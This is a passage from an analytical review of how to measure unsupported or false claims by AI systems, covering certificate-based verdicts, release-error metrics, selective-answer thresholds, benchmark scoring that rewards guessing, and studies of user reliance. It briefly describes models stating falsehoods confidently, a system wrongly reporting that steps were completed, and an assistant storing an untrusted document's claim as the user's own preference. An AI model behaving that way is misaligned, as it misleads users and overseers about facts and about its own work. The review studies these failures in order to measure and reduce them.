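3. The log is finite and a program can check each certificate, so the program can search the log until it finds the valid one.
4. Running the chatbot and then searching its log is therefore a procedure that settles every question in the scope, with proof.

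If no such procedure exists for the chosen scope, standard and budget, the operator can't keep both promises. It can let the chatbot give verdicts without certificates, treat a lack of proof as disproof, or remove the hard questions from the scope. Jülich prefers to keep the questions and add the third status.

The proof is simple and is useful mainly for showing what an operator gives up by insisting on a yes-or-no answer. It depends on strong assumptions, above all that a certificate proves or refutes the claim. Jülich does not assume that the corruption case meets these assumptions, because new evidence can overturn a committee's finding.

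According to Jülich, the operator fixes in advance the conditions for returning Undetermined, and these conditions depend on what the certificates establish. If two adequate certificates support opposite answers, the system must return Undetermined, however confident the model is. Jülich denies that an operator can adjust this option like a confidence threshold to trade coverage against errors.

This holds only while the standard stays the same. If an institution lowered the corruption threshold from $500,000 to $300,000, the original estimate of $300,000 to $800,000 would satisfy that part of the test without any new evidence. Jülich recognises this problem and describes two chatbots whose rates of Undetermined fall by the same amount, one because it obtained new records and the other because its operator excluded every question that needs a congressional finding. He therefore wants outside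 auditors to oversee changes to the scope and standard, and operators to log excluded questions separately. An operator can still adjust the rate under his rule, but outsiders should be able to see how.

### Measuring what the system releases

*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) turns the idea of support into release metrics for assistants that keep a memory across conversations. Such an assistant might read in an untrusted document that the user prefers to make her data public, store a summary, and tell her weeks later, "You asked me to share this information publicly." The assistant retrieved the claim from its memory, but the user never said it.

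Let *U* be the candidate claims that lack support or need a qualification, *P* the candidates that the system passes without a required qualification, and *R* all the responses it releases. He and Yu define two error rates:

unsupported-opportunity release rate = |U ∩ P| / |U|

release contamination = |U ∩ P| / |R|

The first is essentially the escape rate, and the second is close to the unlicensed-release rate. For the assistant that received 1,000 questions, they are therefore 30% and 6.2% respectively.

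He and Yu pair these rates with coverage, the share of legitimately supported queries for which the system releases an accurate and appropriately qualified response. The assistant gave supported answers to 722 of the 800 questions that the evidence could settle. If all 722 were accurate, its coverage would be about 90%, compared with 77% if all questions were counted. Under He and Yu's definition, deferring on a question that the evidence can't settle doesn't lower a system's coverage.

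Their release contamination has a weakness because *R* includes qualified status messages, such as a notice that two records conflict. If the assistant sent such a message in each of its 230 deferrals, *R* would rise from 770 to 1,000 and contamination would fall from 6.2% to 4.8%, although users would still receive the same 48 unsupported answers.

He and Yu compared three release rules on 24 cases they wrote by hand. In 19, the candidate claim was unsafe to release without qualification, and the other five were supported controls. One rule treats anything the model generates or retrieves as fit to assert. Another uses labels that show where a record came from. The third, their own, also checks whether the evidence is current, whether the recipient may see it, and whether sources that appear to agree are independent, so two summaries of the same chat count as one source.

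| Release rule | Unsafe candidates released unqualified | Release contamination | Supported controls passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept anything generated or retrieved | 19 of 19 | 19 of 24 (79.2%) | 5 of 5 |
| Check source labels | 18 of 19 | 18 of 23 (78.3%) | 5 of 5 |
| He and Yu's full check | 0 of 19 | 0 of 7 | 5 of 5 |

The full check blocked 17 of the unsafe candidates. In the other two cases, where stored records disagreed about a location, it released a message about the conflict instead of choosing a location. The poor result for source labels makes sense, because a label can accurately identify the source of a permission that has expired or a preference the user has since changed.

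He and Yu did not test any language model end to end. Their program received claims already in structured form, so it never had to find them in ordinary prose. They wrote both the cases and the rules, and the first comparison rule releases everything by design. The perfect score shows that the program follows its specification on these cases, but it doesn't estimate how many unsupported claims would get through in live use.

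Neither of their error rates reflects how much harm a claim could do. For legal answers, Taranukhin and Shwartz propose a *user-risk weighted warrant error*. A grader first extracts the consequential claims, meaning those that could plausibly change what the user does or how she judges her risk. If *w*(*c*) is the weight of claim *c*, the error is

Σ w(c) × f(c) / Σ w(c),

where *f*(*c*) is 1 if the claim is unsupported, overbroad or out of scope, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that an answer makes three supported claims with a weight of 1 and one unsupported claim about a filing deadline with a weight of 5. A plain count gives an error of 25%, but the weighted error is 5/8, or 62.5%. If the deadline had a weight of 10, the error would be 77%. Since the weights matter so much, Taranukhin and Shwartz want designers to fix their risk criteria before testing and report how the results change under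 other weights.

Taranukhin and Shwartz tried their labels on 18 short answers they had written themselves, three for each of six legal questions. The answers contained 42 claim-source pairs. No answer named an invented source, and every source was on topic, but five of the six answers that simply applied a default rule lacked warrant. Taranukhin and Shwartz chose the questions to separate warrant from simpler citation checks, so the result shows that the measures can differ, but not how often they would for a deployed model.

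### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that a supported claim can be false, as the employee's "12 June" was. Even Jülich's certificates don't prevent this. He considers a congressional committee taken over by interested parties. Its finding could still meet the declared standard, and the chatbot would then assert a claim based on compromised evidence.

Supporters of the view can reply that the certificate at least identifies the finding, so critics know what to dispute. The operator can also raise the standard, for example by requiring proof that a policy is still in force. But no standard can exclude all false evidence when the model answers, so an operator that counts unsupported claims still has to check a sample of licensed answers against the facts later. If 36 of the 722 licensed answers turned out to be false, about 5% of the answers the standard allowed would be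 wrong, and the operator could decide whether to tighten it.

Critics can also object that someone has to choose the standard, and an operator that wants a low rate of unsupported claims can choose a lenient one. Jülich answers that a declared standard can be challenged. In his example, a citizen accepts the committee's finding but asks who set the threshold at $500,000 and on what grounds, and the institution that set it has to answer. Counting false statements also involves choices, since how claims that a grader marks "unsure" are treated can triple the error rate. Where the law is unsettled, Taranukhin and Shwartz would have graders record the disagreement, credit a system that reports it, and penalise one that presents a contested argument as settled.

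These replies don't make rates from different operators comparable. If each company sets its own standard, the one with the lowest rate may just have the weakest standard. An outside body would have to set a common standard, and applying it would take a lot of expert time. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate 125 to 250 hours for a test of 250 legal prompts. Language models could do some of the labeling, but they can make the same mistakes as the systems they grade, so experts would still have to confirm the high-risk labels.

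The third objection is that requiring certificates reduces coverage, because a system may have to withhold an answer that is very probably true. For instance, where He and Yu require two independent sources, their rule blocks a true claim that rests on only one.

One reply is that the system can make a weaker claim instead of staying silent. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) develops this idea for scientific work. When a claim goes further than its evidence, researchers can collect more evidence, weaken the claim, narrow its scope, or present it as a possibility. Li also recommends that they state the stronger claim that the evidence doesn't support. For example, a model's predicted protein structure can support a claim about a candidate structure without proving what the protein does.

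Jülich is less accepting of hedges. "It is likely that the secretary was corrupt" can still work as a verdict, so the chatbot may not use it to avoid the certificate requirement. It may report what the records contain if those statements have their own certificates. A grader who follows Li might license the hedged sentence if the evidence supports that degree of likelihood, while one who follows Jülich would count it as unlicensed. The two graders could therefore report different rates for the same answers unless they first agree on how to treat hedges.

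The lost coverage may also be uneven, because people whose circumstances are poorly documented are likely to get more undetermined answers. Jülich wants operators to track the rate of these answers for each group and give those affected prompt access to review. Some decisions can't wait for better evidence. If a benefits office has to decide a claim by a legal deadline and its system returns Undetermined, the office still needs a rule for what to do next.

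A count of unsupported claims can't measure the harm of unhelpful refusals. All six refusals in Taranukhin and Shwartz's pilot passed the warrant test because they asserted so little. They failed a separate test of whether the response suited the question, because the model could have given each user a supported answer, a correction, or at least some useful guidance. How much coverage an operator should give up to avoid unsupported claims depends on how much harm a bad answer and a missing answer would each do to the user.

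## The view that the choice between answering and deferring should be scored

An assistant that never answers makes no false or unsupported claims, so counting either kind gives it a perfect result. People who favour scoring the choice between answering and deferring want one number that rises with each good answer, falls with each bad one, and stays the same when the system defers. An assistant that always defers then scores zero, and one that guesses freely can score below zero. An operator can decide how much coverage to give up by setting the value of each outcome.

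If each supported answer in the thousand-question example earns 1 point and each unsupported answer loses *L* points, the assistant scores 722 − 48*L* with its gate and 760 − 160*L* without it. The gate blocks 38 supported drafts and 112 unsupported ones, so it improves the score if *L* is greater than 38/112, or about 0.34. The gate lowers both the unlicensed-release rate and coverage, so using only the first measure would favour keeping it and using only coverage would favour removing it, whatever the value of *L*.

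### The threshold for answering

Now suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, a deferral earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L*. If the system's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × L.

Answering beats deferring when this is above zero, which happens when

p > L / (1 + L).

If *L* is 3, the system should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 75%. Answering gains 0.2 points on average when that chance is 80% and loses 0.2 when it is 70%. The threshold is 50% when *L* is 1 and 90% when *L* is 9. When *L* is 0, the system should always answer, however unlikely it is to be right.

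Deferring may also have a downside, for instance if a support team has to handle the question. If each deferral loses *d* points, the threshold falls to (*L* − *d*)/(1 + *L*). With *L* at 3 and *d* at 0.4, the system should answer when its chance of being right exceeds 65%.

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out this kind of rule in papers from 1957 and 1970 on machines that read printed characters and could reject a character instead of guessing. He showed that, if correct readings, errors and rejections each have a fixed score, the best policy is to reject a character whenever the probability of its most likely reading falls below a threshold set by those scores.

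Chow's rule depends on accurate probabilities. If a model assigns a 90% chance to being right but is right only 60% of the time, it will answer when *L* is 3 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often it is right.

### Reading a risk-coverage curve

Selective classification, a branch of machine learning that grew out of Chow's work, describes what happens at every threshold, so that an operator can apply its own costs afterwards. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, sets coverage against *selective risk*. If a system answers only when its confidence is at least τ, then

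selective risk(τ) = wrong answers / questions answered.

Raising τ lowers coverage and, if the confidence scores are informative, usually lowers risk. Plotting risk against coverage gives the *risk-coverage curve*.

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) gives two points on such a curve for a model trained for people who write systematic reviews. The model reads an article about a randomized medical trial and classifies a treatment's effect on an outcome as a significant increase, a significant decrease or no significant difference. On 1,218 test questions from 333 articles, it was wrong 7.31% of the time. Among the 80% of answers in which it was most confident, the error rate was 2.6%.

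These rates correspond to about 89 errors in all 1,218 answers and about 25 in the 974 most confident. The other 244 answers must contain about 64 errors, an error rate of 26%. A reviewer who checked only the least confident fifth by hand could catch about 72% of the errors.

Whether the reviewer should check the questions by hand depends on how serious an error would be. The scores below count each hand-checked question as a deferral, worth 0 points.

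| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Score if the model answers everything | Score if it answers the most confident 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1,040 | 924 |
| 3 | 75% | 862 | 874 |
| 9 | 90% | 328 | 724 |

With a penalty of 3, the two policies nearly tie, because the model was right on about 74% of the least confident fifth of answers, just under the threshold. Using the same curve, a reviewer for whom an error does little harm should accept all the answers, while one preparing a treatment guideline would probably want to check at least that fifth.

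Li also tested whether a larger model could take over the difficult questions. A sister model, trained on more articles, passed the questions it had answered least confidently to Gemma 4 31B. The pair's estimated accuracy was lower than that of the sister model alone at every deferral rate tested. The value of a deferral depends on who receives the question, and a human expert might have done better than Gemma.

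Shen proves that rescaling confidence scores with any strictly increasing function leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged, because the answers stay in the same order. Calibration lets the operator identify which score corresponds to a 75% chance of being right, but if right and wrong answers receive the same confidence scores, no threshold will separate them.

### Certified thresholds

A curve drawn from past questions is only an estimate, and an operator who picks the best point on it may be picking a lucky one. Shen describes a way to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee:

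1. The operator sets a risk budget, such as at most 20% of released answers wrong, and labels a calibration set of questions.
2. For each candidate threshold, a program counts the answers at or above it and the errors among them.
3. The program calculates the Clopper-Pearson bound. This is the highest true error rate at which so few errors would still occur at least 5% of the time.
4. It chooses the lowest threshold whose bound is within the budget. If there is none, the system defers on every question.

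If *n* answers contain no errors, the bound equals 1 − 0.05^(1/n), so an operator with a single fixed threshold needs 29 answers without an error to certify a rate of at most 10%. With one error, the number rises to 46. Trying several thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, so Shen divides the 5% by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, certifying the 10% rate takes at least 57 answers without an error.

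The guarantee covers the long-run error rate among the questions the system answers. If operators followed this procedure with many calibration sets, that rate would be within budget for at least 95% of them. The threshold rule in *LabourCrew* gives a weaker guarantee because it controls only the average rate across calibration sets.

Shen tried the method on 11 small open-weight models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters), using 200 calibration questions for each of two multiple-choice tests. One test contains school science questions, and the other, TruthfulQA, has wrong options based on common misconceptions. Each model output a numerical confidence with each answer. Of the 22 combinations of model and test, only three qualified for a certified threshold at a 20% risk budget, and none did at 10%.

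The best result came from Qwen2.5-14B, which answered 99.8% of the science questions and got 8.1% of those wrong. The 200 calibration questions didn't provide enough evidence to certify an error rate below 10%. On TruthfulQA, the same model could answer only 43.6% of the questions under its certificate, and 14.2% of those answers were wrong.

A certificate is void if the live questions differ from the calibration questions in ways that affect the errors. Shen tested such a change by applying thresholds set on the science questions to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the 20% error budget, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B had an error rate of 30.8%, but an operator who monitored only coverage would have missed the problem because the model still answered 99.8% of the questions.

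For the expenses assistant, a new travel policy or users from another national office could have the same effect. The operator would have to label new questions and certify the threshold again.

### Why accuracy tests reward guessing

Developers choose and tune models partly by their scores on public tests, most of which set *L* to zero. In a 2025 OpenAI preprint, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Tauman Kalai and three colleagues argue that this is one reason models still state falsehoods with confidence.

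Kalai and colleagues first explain why pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text, leads to such errors. They show that a model that produces only valid statements could also be used to sort valid statements from invalid ones, so generating valid statements is at least as hard as sorting them. Roughly, the rate of false output is at least twice the rate of sorting errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that helps with sorting. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong.

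Later training can teach a model to say "I don't know", so this result doesn't make false statements inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues argue that tests discourage this response. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and a deferral earn 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than deferring. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that defers. Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, since guessing still raises its expected score when the search finds nothing.

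Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for deferring. The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10 and can give partial credit, but "I don't know" may still score lower under its rubric than a fair answer that contains a false statement.

OpenAI's SimpleQA results show how much the penalty matters. In that test, o4-mini answered nearly every question and gpt-5-thinking-mini only about half. If *L* is zero, o4-mini scores two points higher. It scores lower once *L* is above about 0.04, so its extra guesses were worthwhile only if a wrong answer did almost no harm. When *L* is 1, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4, and both would have scored higher by deferring on every question.

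Kalai and colleagues want to change how existing tests are scored, because they doubt that building more tests of false statements would be enough while the main leaderboards continue to reward guessing. They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question's instructions. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*), so the model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. The penalty formula is a rearrangement of the threshold formula. A target of 75% gives a penalty of 3, although the preprint lists it as 2.

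Stating the penalty openly is central to the proposal, which was later called an *open rubric*. Suppose one model answers only when it is 90% confident and another answers at 50%. If the test hides the penalty, which model scores better may depend only on whose threshold happens to suit it. If the test states the penalty, a single model can adjust its threshold to do well at any penalty, and an evaluator can check whether it does. For example, a model told to answer only above 90% confidence has failed if a quarter of its answers are wrong.

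*Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Horokh and Rizzo's (2026) notes on a lecture by Kalai at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes an experiment on the effect of the rubric. In the experiment, a procedure ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 twice each on every SimpleQA question, then asked the same model whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the procedure returned the first answer. Otherwise, it returned "I don't know".

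The procedure reduced both false and correct answers. It raised the models' net scores under an open rubric but lowered them under a closed one. A developer who wanted a high score under the closed rubric would therefore have a reason to leave the procedure out, even if users would prefer fewer false answers. Merely telling the models that deferring earned partial credit also made all four defer more often.

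### What AA-Omniscience measures

*AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses a fixed penalty of this kind (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, science, and the humanities and social sciences. The main score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so *L* is 1 and a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. At the launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one.

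The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model didn't get right. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the benchmark, at 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The 86% applies to the 43% of questions it didn't get right, so it answered about 37% of all questions incorrectly. It gave a partial answer or none to the remaining 6%. Its score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, was therefore about 20.

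The rate usefully shows that GPT-5.5 seldom deferred when it lacked the right answer, but it doesn't show how often a user would receive a false one. A model that got 90% of questions right, got 9% wrong and left 1% unanswered would have a hallucination rate of 90%. One that got 40% right, got 30% wrong and left 30% unanswered would have a rate of 50%, despite giving more false answers.

Newer models defer far more often. Two of the figures for each model in the table are published, and the rest are calculated from them. The shares may not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

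| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or unanswered | Hallucination rate | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5, earlier question set | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 | −54 |

The GPT-5.5 results aren't directly comparable with the other two because version 1.1 of the benchmark, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. Most models' scores fell as a result.

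Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on version 1.1, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score. Fable would rank above Carbon if the penalty for a wrong answer were below about 0.54 points. At the benchmark's penalty of 1, Carbon leads by 8 points, and at a penalty of 3 it leads by about 43. A buyer who knows how much harm an error would do can work out such a ranking only if the published results include the shares of right and wrong answers as well as the final score.

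The lowest hallucination rate doesn't guarantee the best score either. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% but was not among the top three models by score, so its score was at most 46. It therefore got at most about 48% of the questions right and left at least about half unanswered or only partly answered.

### Confidence, averages and costs

A system can be rightly confident without having any evidence about the specific case. If the assistant that never opens a policy puts its chance of being right at 95%, it is perfectly calibrated. Under the threshold rule, it can then answer whenever *L* is below 19, even though none of its answers is supported.

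A model's stated confidence can also be a poor guide to its errors. Shen measured how often a model gave higher confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance would give 50%. The best result among the small models was about 66%, and Gemma3-12B scored only 51% on the science questions, although it answered 89% of them correctly. The typical stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests, regardless of its accuracy.

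Supporters can reply that the threshold rule doesn't require stated confidence. An operator can estimate the chance that an answer is right from the evidence, using signals such as whether the system found a current policy and whether its sources agree. The operator can also give 1 point only for licensed answers and subtract *L* for unlicensed ones, so that an assistant that never opens a policy loses *L* on every answer. Test designers can also label in advance the questions on which the evidence calls for deferral. Jülich would still object to an adjustable *L*, because he doesn't think an operator may accept answers that lack grounds in order to answer more questions.

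This reply is persuasive, but it makes the score depend on the evidence standard, and people disagree about who should set that standard. Scoring the decision can show how to weigh unsupported answers against deferrals, but someone still has to determine which answers are unsupported.

A guarantee about an average is also of little use in judging a particular answer. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them to employees in a small national office. If 30 of those 100 answers are wrong, and 20 of the other 900 are, the overall error rate is 5% and the system meets a 5% limit. An employee in the small office still has a 30% chance of getting a wrong answer, and she can't learn this from the guarantee.

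The operator could certify a separate threshold for each office. This would address differences between offices, but each office would need its own labelled questions, at least 57 for a 10% budget with 20 candidate thresholds. Differences within each office would remain. Even a perfect certificate can't identify which answers are wrong, so an employee who wants to contest her deadline needs the policy behind it.

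An auditor can at least inspect individual decisions. In one of Shen's examples, Qwen2.5-14B answered a legal question about domestic violence with a stated confidence of 90%. Calibration lowered this to 69.6%, just below the certified threshold of 70.2%, so the system deferred. The model's answer was wrong. The auditor can tell from these numbers why the system withheld the answer, but not what was wrong with it.

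The remaining difficulty is choosing the penalty, *L*. Horokh and Rizzo give the example of a birthday, which may be harmless to get wrong in casual conversation but dangerous in a hospital that uses it to match a patient with a treatment. One fixed *L* can't suit both uses. Artificial Analysis similarly distinguishes inventing a fact, which a model should never do, from attempting new code that might fail, which a programmer may welcome. If a test suite can easily catch the failure, a penalty near zero may be right.

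Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm and that a general test can't account for the harm to every user, but they argue that a stated target can be useful even if it is arbitrary. Good performance at targets of 50%, 75% and 90% shows that a model can follow instructions about risk, so a hospital can set a stricter target than a quiz app. Evaluators can also publish results for several penalties, which would reveal reversals like the one between Fable and Carbon.

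Supporters of this view also accept that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories. A system can hedge, ask a question or leave out a doubtful detail. Leaving out details matters for long answers. If an answer makes ten independent claims, each with a 97% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 74%. If an answer scores 1 when it has no errors and −3 when it has any, and deferring scores 0, the system should answer only when that chance is above 75%. Removing one claim raises it to about 76%, so the system can give the user nine claims instead of none.

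Someone still has to choose the penalty *L*, and users rarely say how much a wrong answer would harm them. An employee who relies on a wrong deadline can lose her whole claim, while one who checks it with finance loses nothing. An operator who doesn't know how often people check can only guess at the right penalty.

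## The view that what people do with the answer should be counted

An operator has to observe what people do after reading an answer to learn how often they check it. Some people think operators should mainly measure this behavior, because an unsupported claim that the reader ignores does little harm, while the same claim in a court filing or a treatment plan can decide a case or hurt a patient. Counting false or unsupported claims gives both the same weight unless someone guesses at their consequences in advance.

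Good answers from a model don't guarantee good decisions by its users. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews a study in which members of the public used leading models to identify a medical condition and decide what to do about it. The users did worse than the models did alone, and no better than people who relied on their ordinary resources. Someone who had tested only the models' answers would have expected the users to benefit.

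The basic measure multiplies two quantities:

unwarranted actions per question = unlicensed answers per question × share of those answers acted on.

In the thousand-question example, users received 48 unlicensed answers. If they acted on half of them, they took 24 unwarranted actions. Suppose the operator then improves the system so that it releases only 24 unlicensed answers per 1,000 questions, but users come to trust it so much that they act on all 24. Users still take 24 unwarranted actions, even though the number of unlicensed answers has halved.

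The share acted on depends partly on checking. Blanchard and colleagues separate being sceptical of an answer, verifying it and relying on it, and they also separate attempting to verify an answer from succeeding. If users check a share *c* of the unlicensed answers, a share *s* of those checks uncovers the problem, and users act on every answer they haven't caught, then

share acted on = 1 − c × s.

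If users check 60% of the answers and five in six checks succeed, they act on half of the answers. If they checked every answer at the same success rate, they would still act on one in six, or 8 of the original 48. Reminders to check can't reduce the number below 8. To do that, an operator also has to help more checks succeed, for example by linking to the exact passage instead of a 40-page policy.

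### How to observe an action

Each kind of record captures part of what a user did.

| Record | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | The user changed or removed a claim before using the text | Claims she believed and acted on without copying them; whether she edited for accuracy or style |
| Overrides | The user chose something other than what the system recommended | Whether she was right to, and whether users who agreed had relied on the system |
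| Clicks on sources | The user opened a cited page | Whether she read it, and any checks she made elsewhere |
| Filings | The claim reached a court or an official | Claims that someone removed in time, and errors that nobody spotted |
| Tool calls | A program took a step, and when | Whether it would have taken the step anyway |
| Follow-up surveys | What the user remembers doing, and why | Errors she never noticed and actions she forgot |

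Clicks are easy to log, but they don't show why people did or didn't check an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of displaying a model's uncertainty and recorded link clicks and web searches as well as what participants said they had done. People agreed with the model most often under one display and checked its answers least under another. The researchers suggest that people who checked least may have been able to judge the answer's reliability from the display itself. One of those participants gave a less reassuring reason, that the tool seemed to summarise all the key information.

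A change in the interface can also change what a click means. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking, found that showing the evidence next to the answer can greatly increase engagement with sources, compared with the usual practice of linking to them. A user who reads the passage on the same screen has checked the source without clicking.

Surveys can provide the missing reasons. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) asked people why they verified AI-generated information; 58.5% said they wanted to be sure of it for themselves, and 52.2% said they checked before passing it on. The survey also found that people didn't verify answers consistently, even though they thought it important to be able to. The two percentages describe motives, so they can't be used as *c* in the formula.

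### Over-reliance and under-reliance

An assistant that everyone ignored would cause no unwarranted actions. Counting only unwarranted actions would therefore give a useless system a perfect score, just as counting only errors does for a system that always defers. The measure should also count the good answers that people failed to use.

*Over-reliance* is acting on an answer that doesn't deserve it, and *under-reliance* is rejecting or ignoring one that does. Most experimenters define "deserve" by whether the answer is correct. A well-known measure of this kind comes from Max Schemmer and colleagues, who proposed it in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). Each participant answers a question alone, sees the system's advice, and then gives a final answer. The researcher, who knows the correct answer, calculates two rates:

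relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice.

Suppose participants start with a wrong answer and get correct advice in 40 cases, and switch to the correct answer in 30 of them. Their relative AI reliance is 75%, and they under-relied in the other 25%. If they start with a correct answer and get wrong advice in 20 cases, and keep their answer in 12, their relative self-reliance is 60%, and they over-relied in the other 40%. Someone who always follows the advice scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. A plain rate of agreement with the system would not separate under-reliance from over-reliance.

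Experiments suggest that some design choices affect both rates. According to Blanchard and colleagues, explanations without sources can make people rely more on both right and wrong answers, which would raise the first rate and lower the second. People tend to rely less on wrong answers when the system cites sources or leaves inconsistencies visible. In the studies they reviewed, a general warning that the model can make mistakes had little or no effect, but telling people where a system tends to fail helped them catch errors and rely on it appropriately.

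The measure is harder to apply to a deployed system because it needs a first answer from the user. The employee who asks for her expenses deadline probably has no date in mind, and asking her to write one down might make her more likely to stick to that date. The measure also gives credit for following a lucky guess. Graders who care about evidence would have to label the advice licensed or unlicensed instead of right or wrong, and decide what the participant should have done given the evidence she had.

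Experimenters also choose how often the advice is wrong. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), all fifteen answers that a model extracted from documents were accurate, so the researchers also asked it to write plausible but incorrect ones. An experiment like this can help estimate the share of bad answers people act on, but not how many bad answers they get. The estimated share applies to live use only if real errors are about as hard to spot as the ones written for the experiment.

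### What users reject, check and notice

Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, studied an assistant built into the patient records system of an academic medical centre. Staff could give each response a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the researchers counted a thumbs down as a rejection. Between September 2025 and April 2026, staff left feedback on 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%), which gives an idea of how much feedback an operator can expect.

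Unell and colleagues used this feedback to train a simple statistical model that predicts, before the assistant responds, whether the user will reject the response. It uses the wording of the query, the user's job and department, and which of two language models will respond. Each week for 19 weeks, they tested it on the new feedback and then added that feedback to its training data. Its AUROC was 0.719 (95% confidence interval 0.670 to 0.767), meaning it ranked a random query whose response was rejected as riskier than a random one whose response was accepted about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

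An operator could use these predictions to defer or to warn the user, but the predictions are still too weak to be used alone for either purpose. The test covered 427 queries with feedback, of which users rejected 168. At a strict setting, the predictor flagged 25 queries, and users had rejected 22 of them. Deferring on those 25 would withhold only three answers that users had not rejected, but it would prevent only 13% of the rejections. At the loosest setting, the predictor caught 167 of the 168 rejections, but it flagged 415 of the 427 queries to do so. If nearly every response carries a warning, users are likely to stop reading the warnings.

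A rejection doesn't prove that the response was wrong. In the cardiology department, physicians rejected 9 of 10 responses, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. Physicians who gave reasons complained of false information and missing clinical details. Unell and colleagues suggest that physicians expect more specific answers and that nurse practitioners may find a general summary sufficient. The nurse practitioners may also have missed some errors. The feedback isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because nobody graded the responses against the patients' records.

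The second possibility matters more for counting unwarranted actions. A clinician who believes an unsupported summary has no reason to click thumbs down. She may click thumbs up or give no rating, and then act on the summary. To find these cases, the hospital would have to grade a random sample of the responses that staff didn't reject and trace what the staff did next.

Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, tested whether showing sources prompts people to check AI answers. They ran a conjoint experiment with 1,417 participants in Germany. In this kind of experiment, researchers vary several features of an example at once to find out which ones affect people's choices. The examples were AI answers to questions about the 2024 European elections, and the features included a disclaimer, the cited sources, the topic, and whether the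 answer was accurate.

Neither disclaimers nor cited sources made participants significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer. Highly credible sources made them less likely to do so, whether or not they trusted those sources. Participants mainly chose to verify answers they already doubted. An operator that adds respected citations could therefore reduce the number of unlicensed answers but raise the share of them that users act on, as in the example where the number of unwarranted actions stayed at 24.

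Knor and colleagues measured what people said they would check, which may differ from what they do. Their result is also compatible with the finding that citations are associated with less reliance on wrong answers. A reader may notice that a cited source looks unsuitable and reject the answer without opening the link. If the source looks respectable but doesn't support the claim, the reader has no such clue. Taranukhin and Shwartz's test of legal warrant is meant to catch this kind of error.

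Asking users how many errors they noticed isn't a reliable alternative. In *A Taxonomy of Confabulations and the Perception-Reality Gap* (Chen and Kristensson, 2026), 24 people edited virtual-reality scenes by giving spoken commands to a system that used OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The researchers reviewed all 1,612 exchanges and found errors in 437, then compared each person's errors with the number that person had reported after finishing a scene.

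| Scene | Median actual errors | Median errors reported | Correlation across users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loft | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Office | 6 | 2 | 0.15 |
| City | 10.5 | 4 | 0.30 |

In the loft, people who had more errors also reported more. In the other two scenes, the correlation was not statistically significant, and Chen and Kristensson conclude that people lose track when there are many errors. With only 24 people, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant, so a weaker one may have gone undetected. The medians still put the three scenes in the right order. A survey like this might therefore help an operator compare two versions of a system that differ greatly, but it would badly underestimate the number of errors in both.

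Users also reported errors that hadn't happened. In the city scene, 11 of the 24 said the system had left out an object they asked for, although it never had. The system had told six of those 11 that it had completed a step when it hadn't. Some of the "missing" buildings were probably in the wrong place, where the user didn't see them.

### When a program acts on the answer

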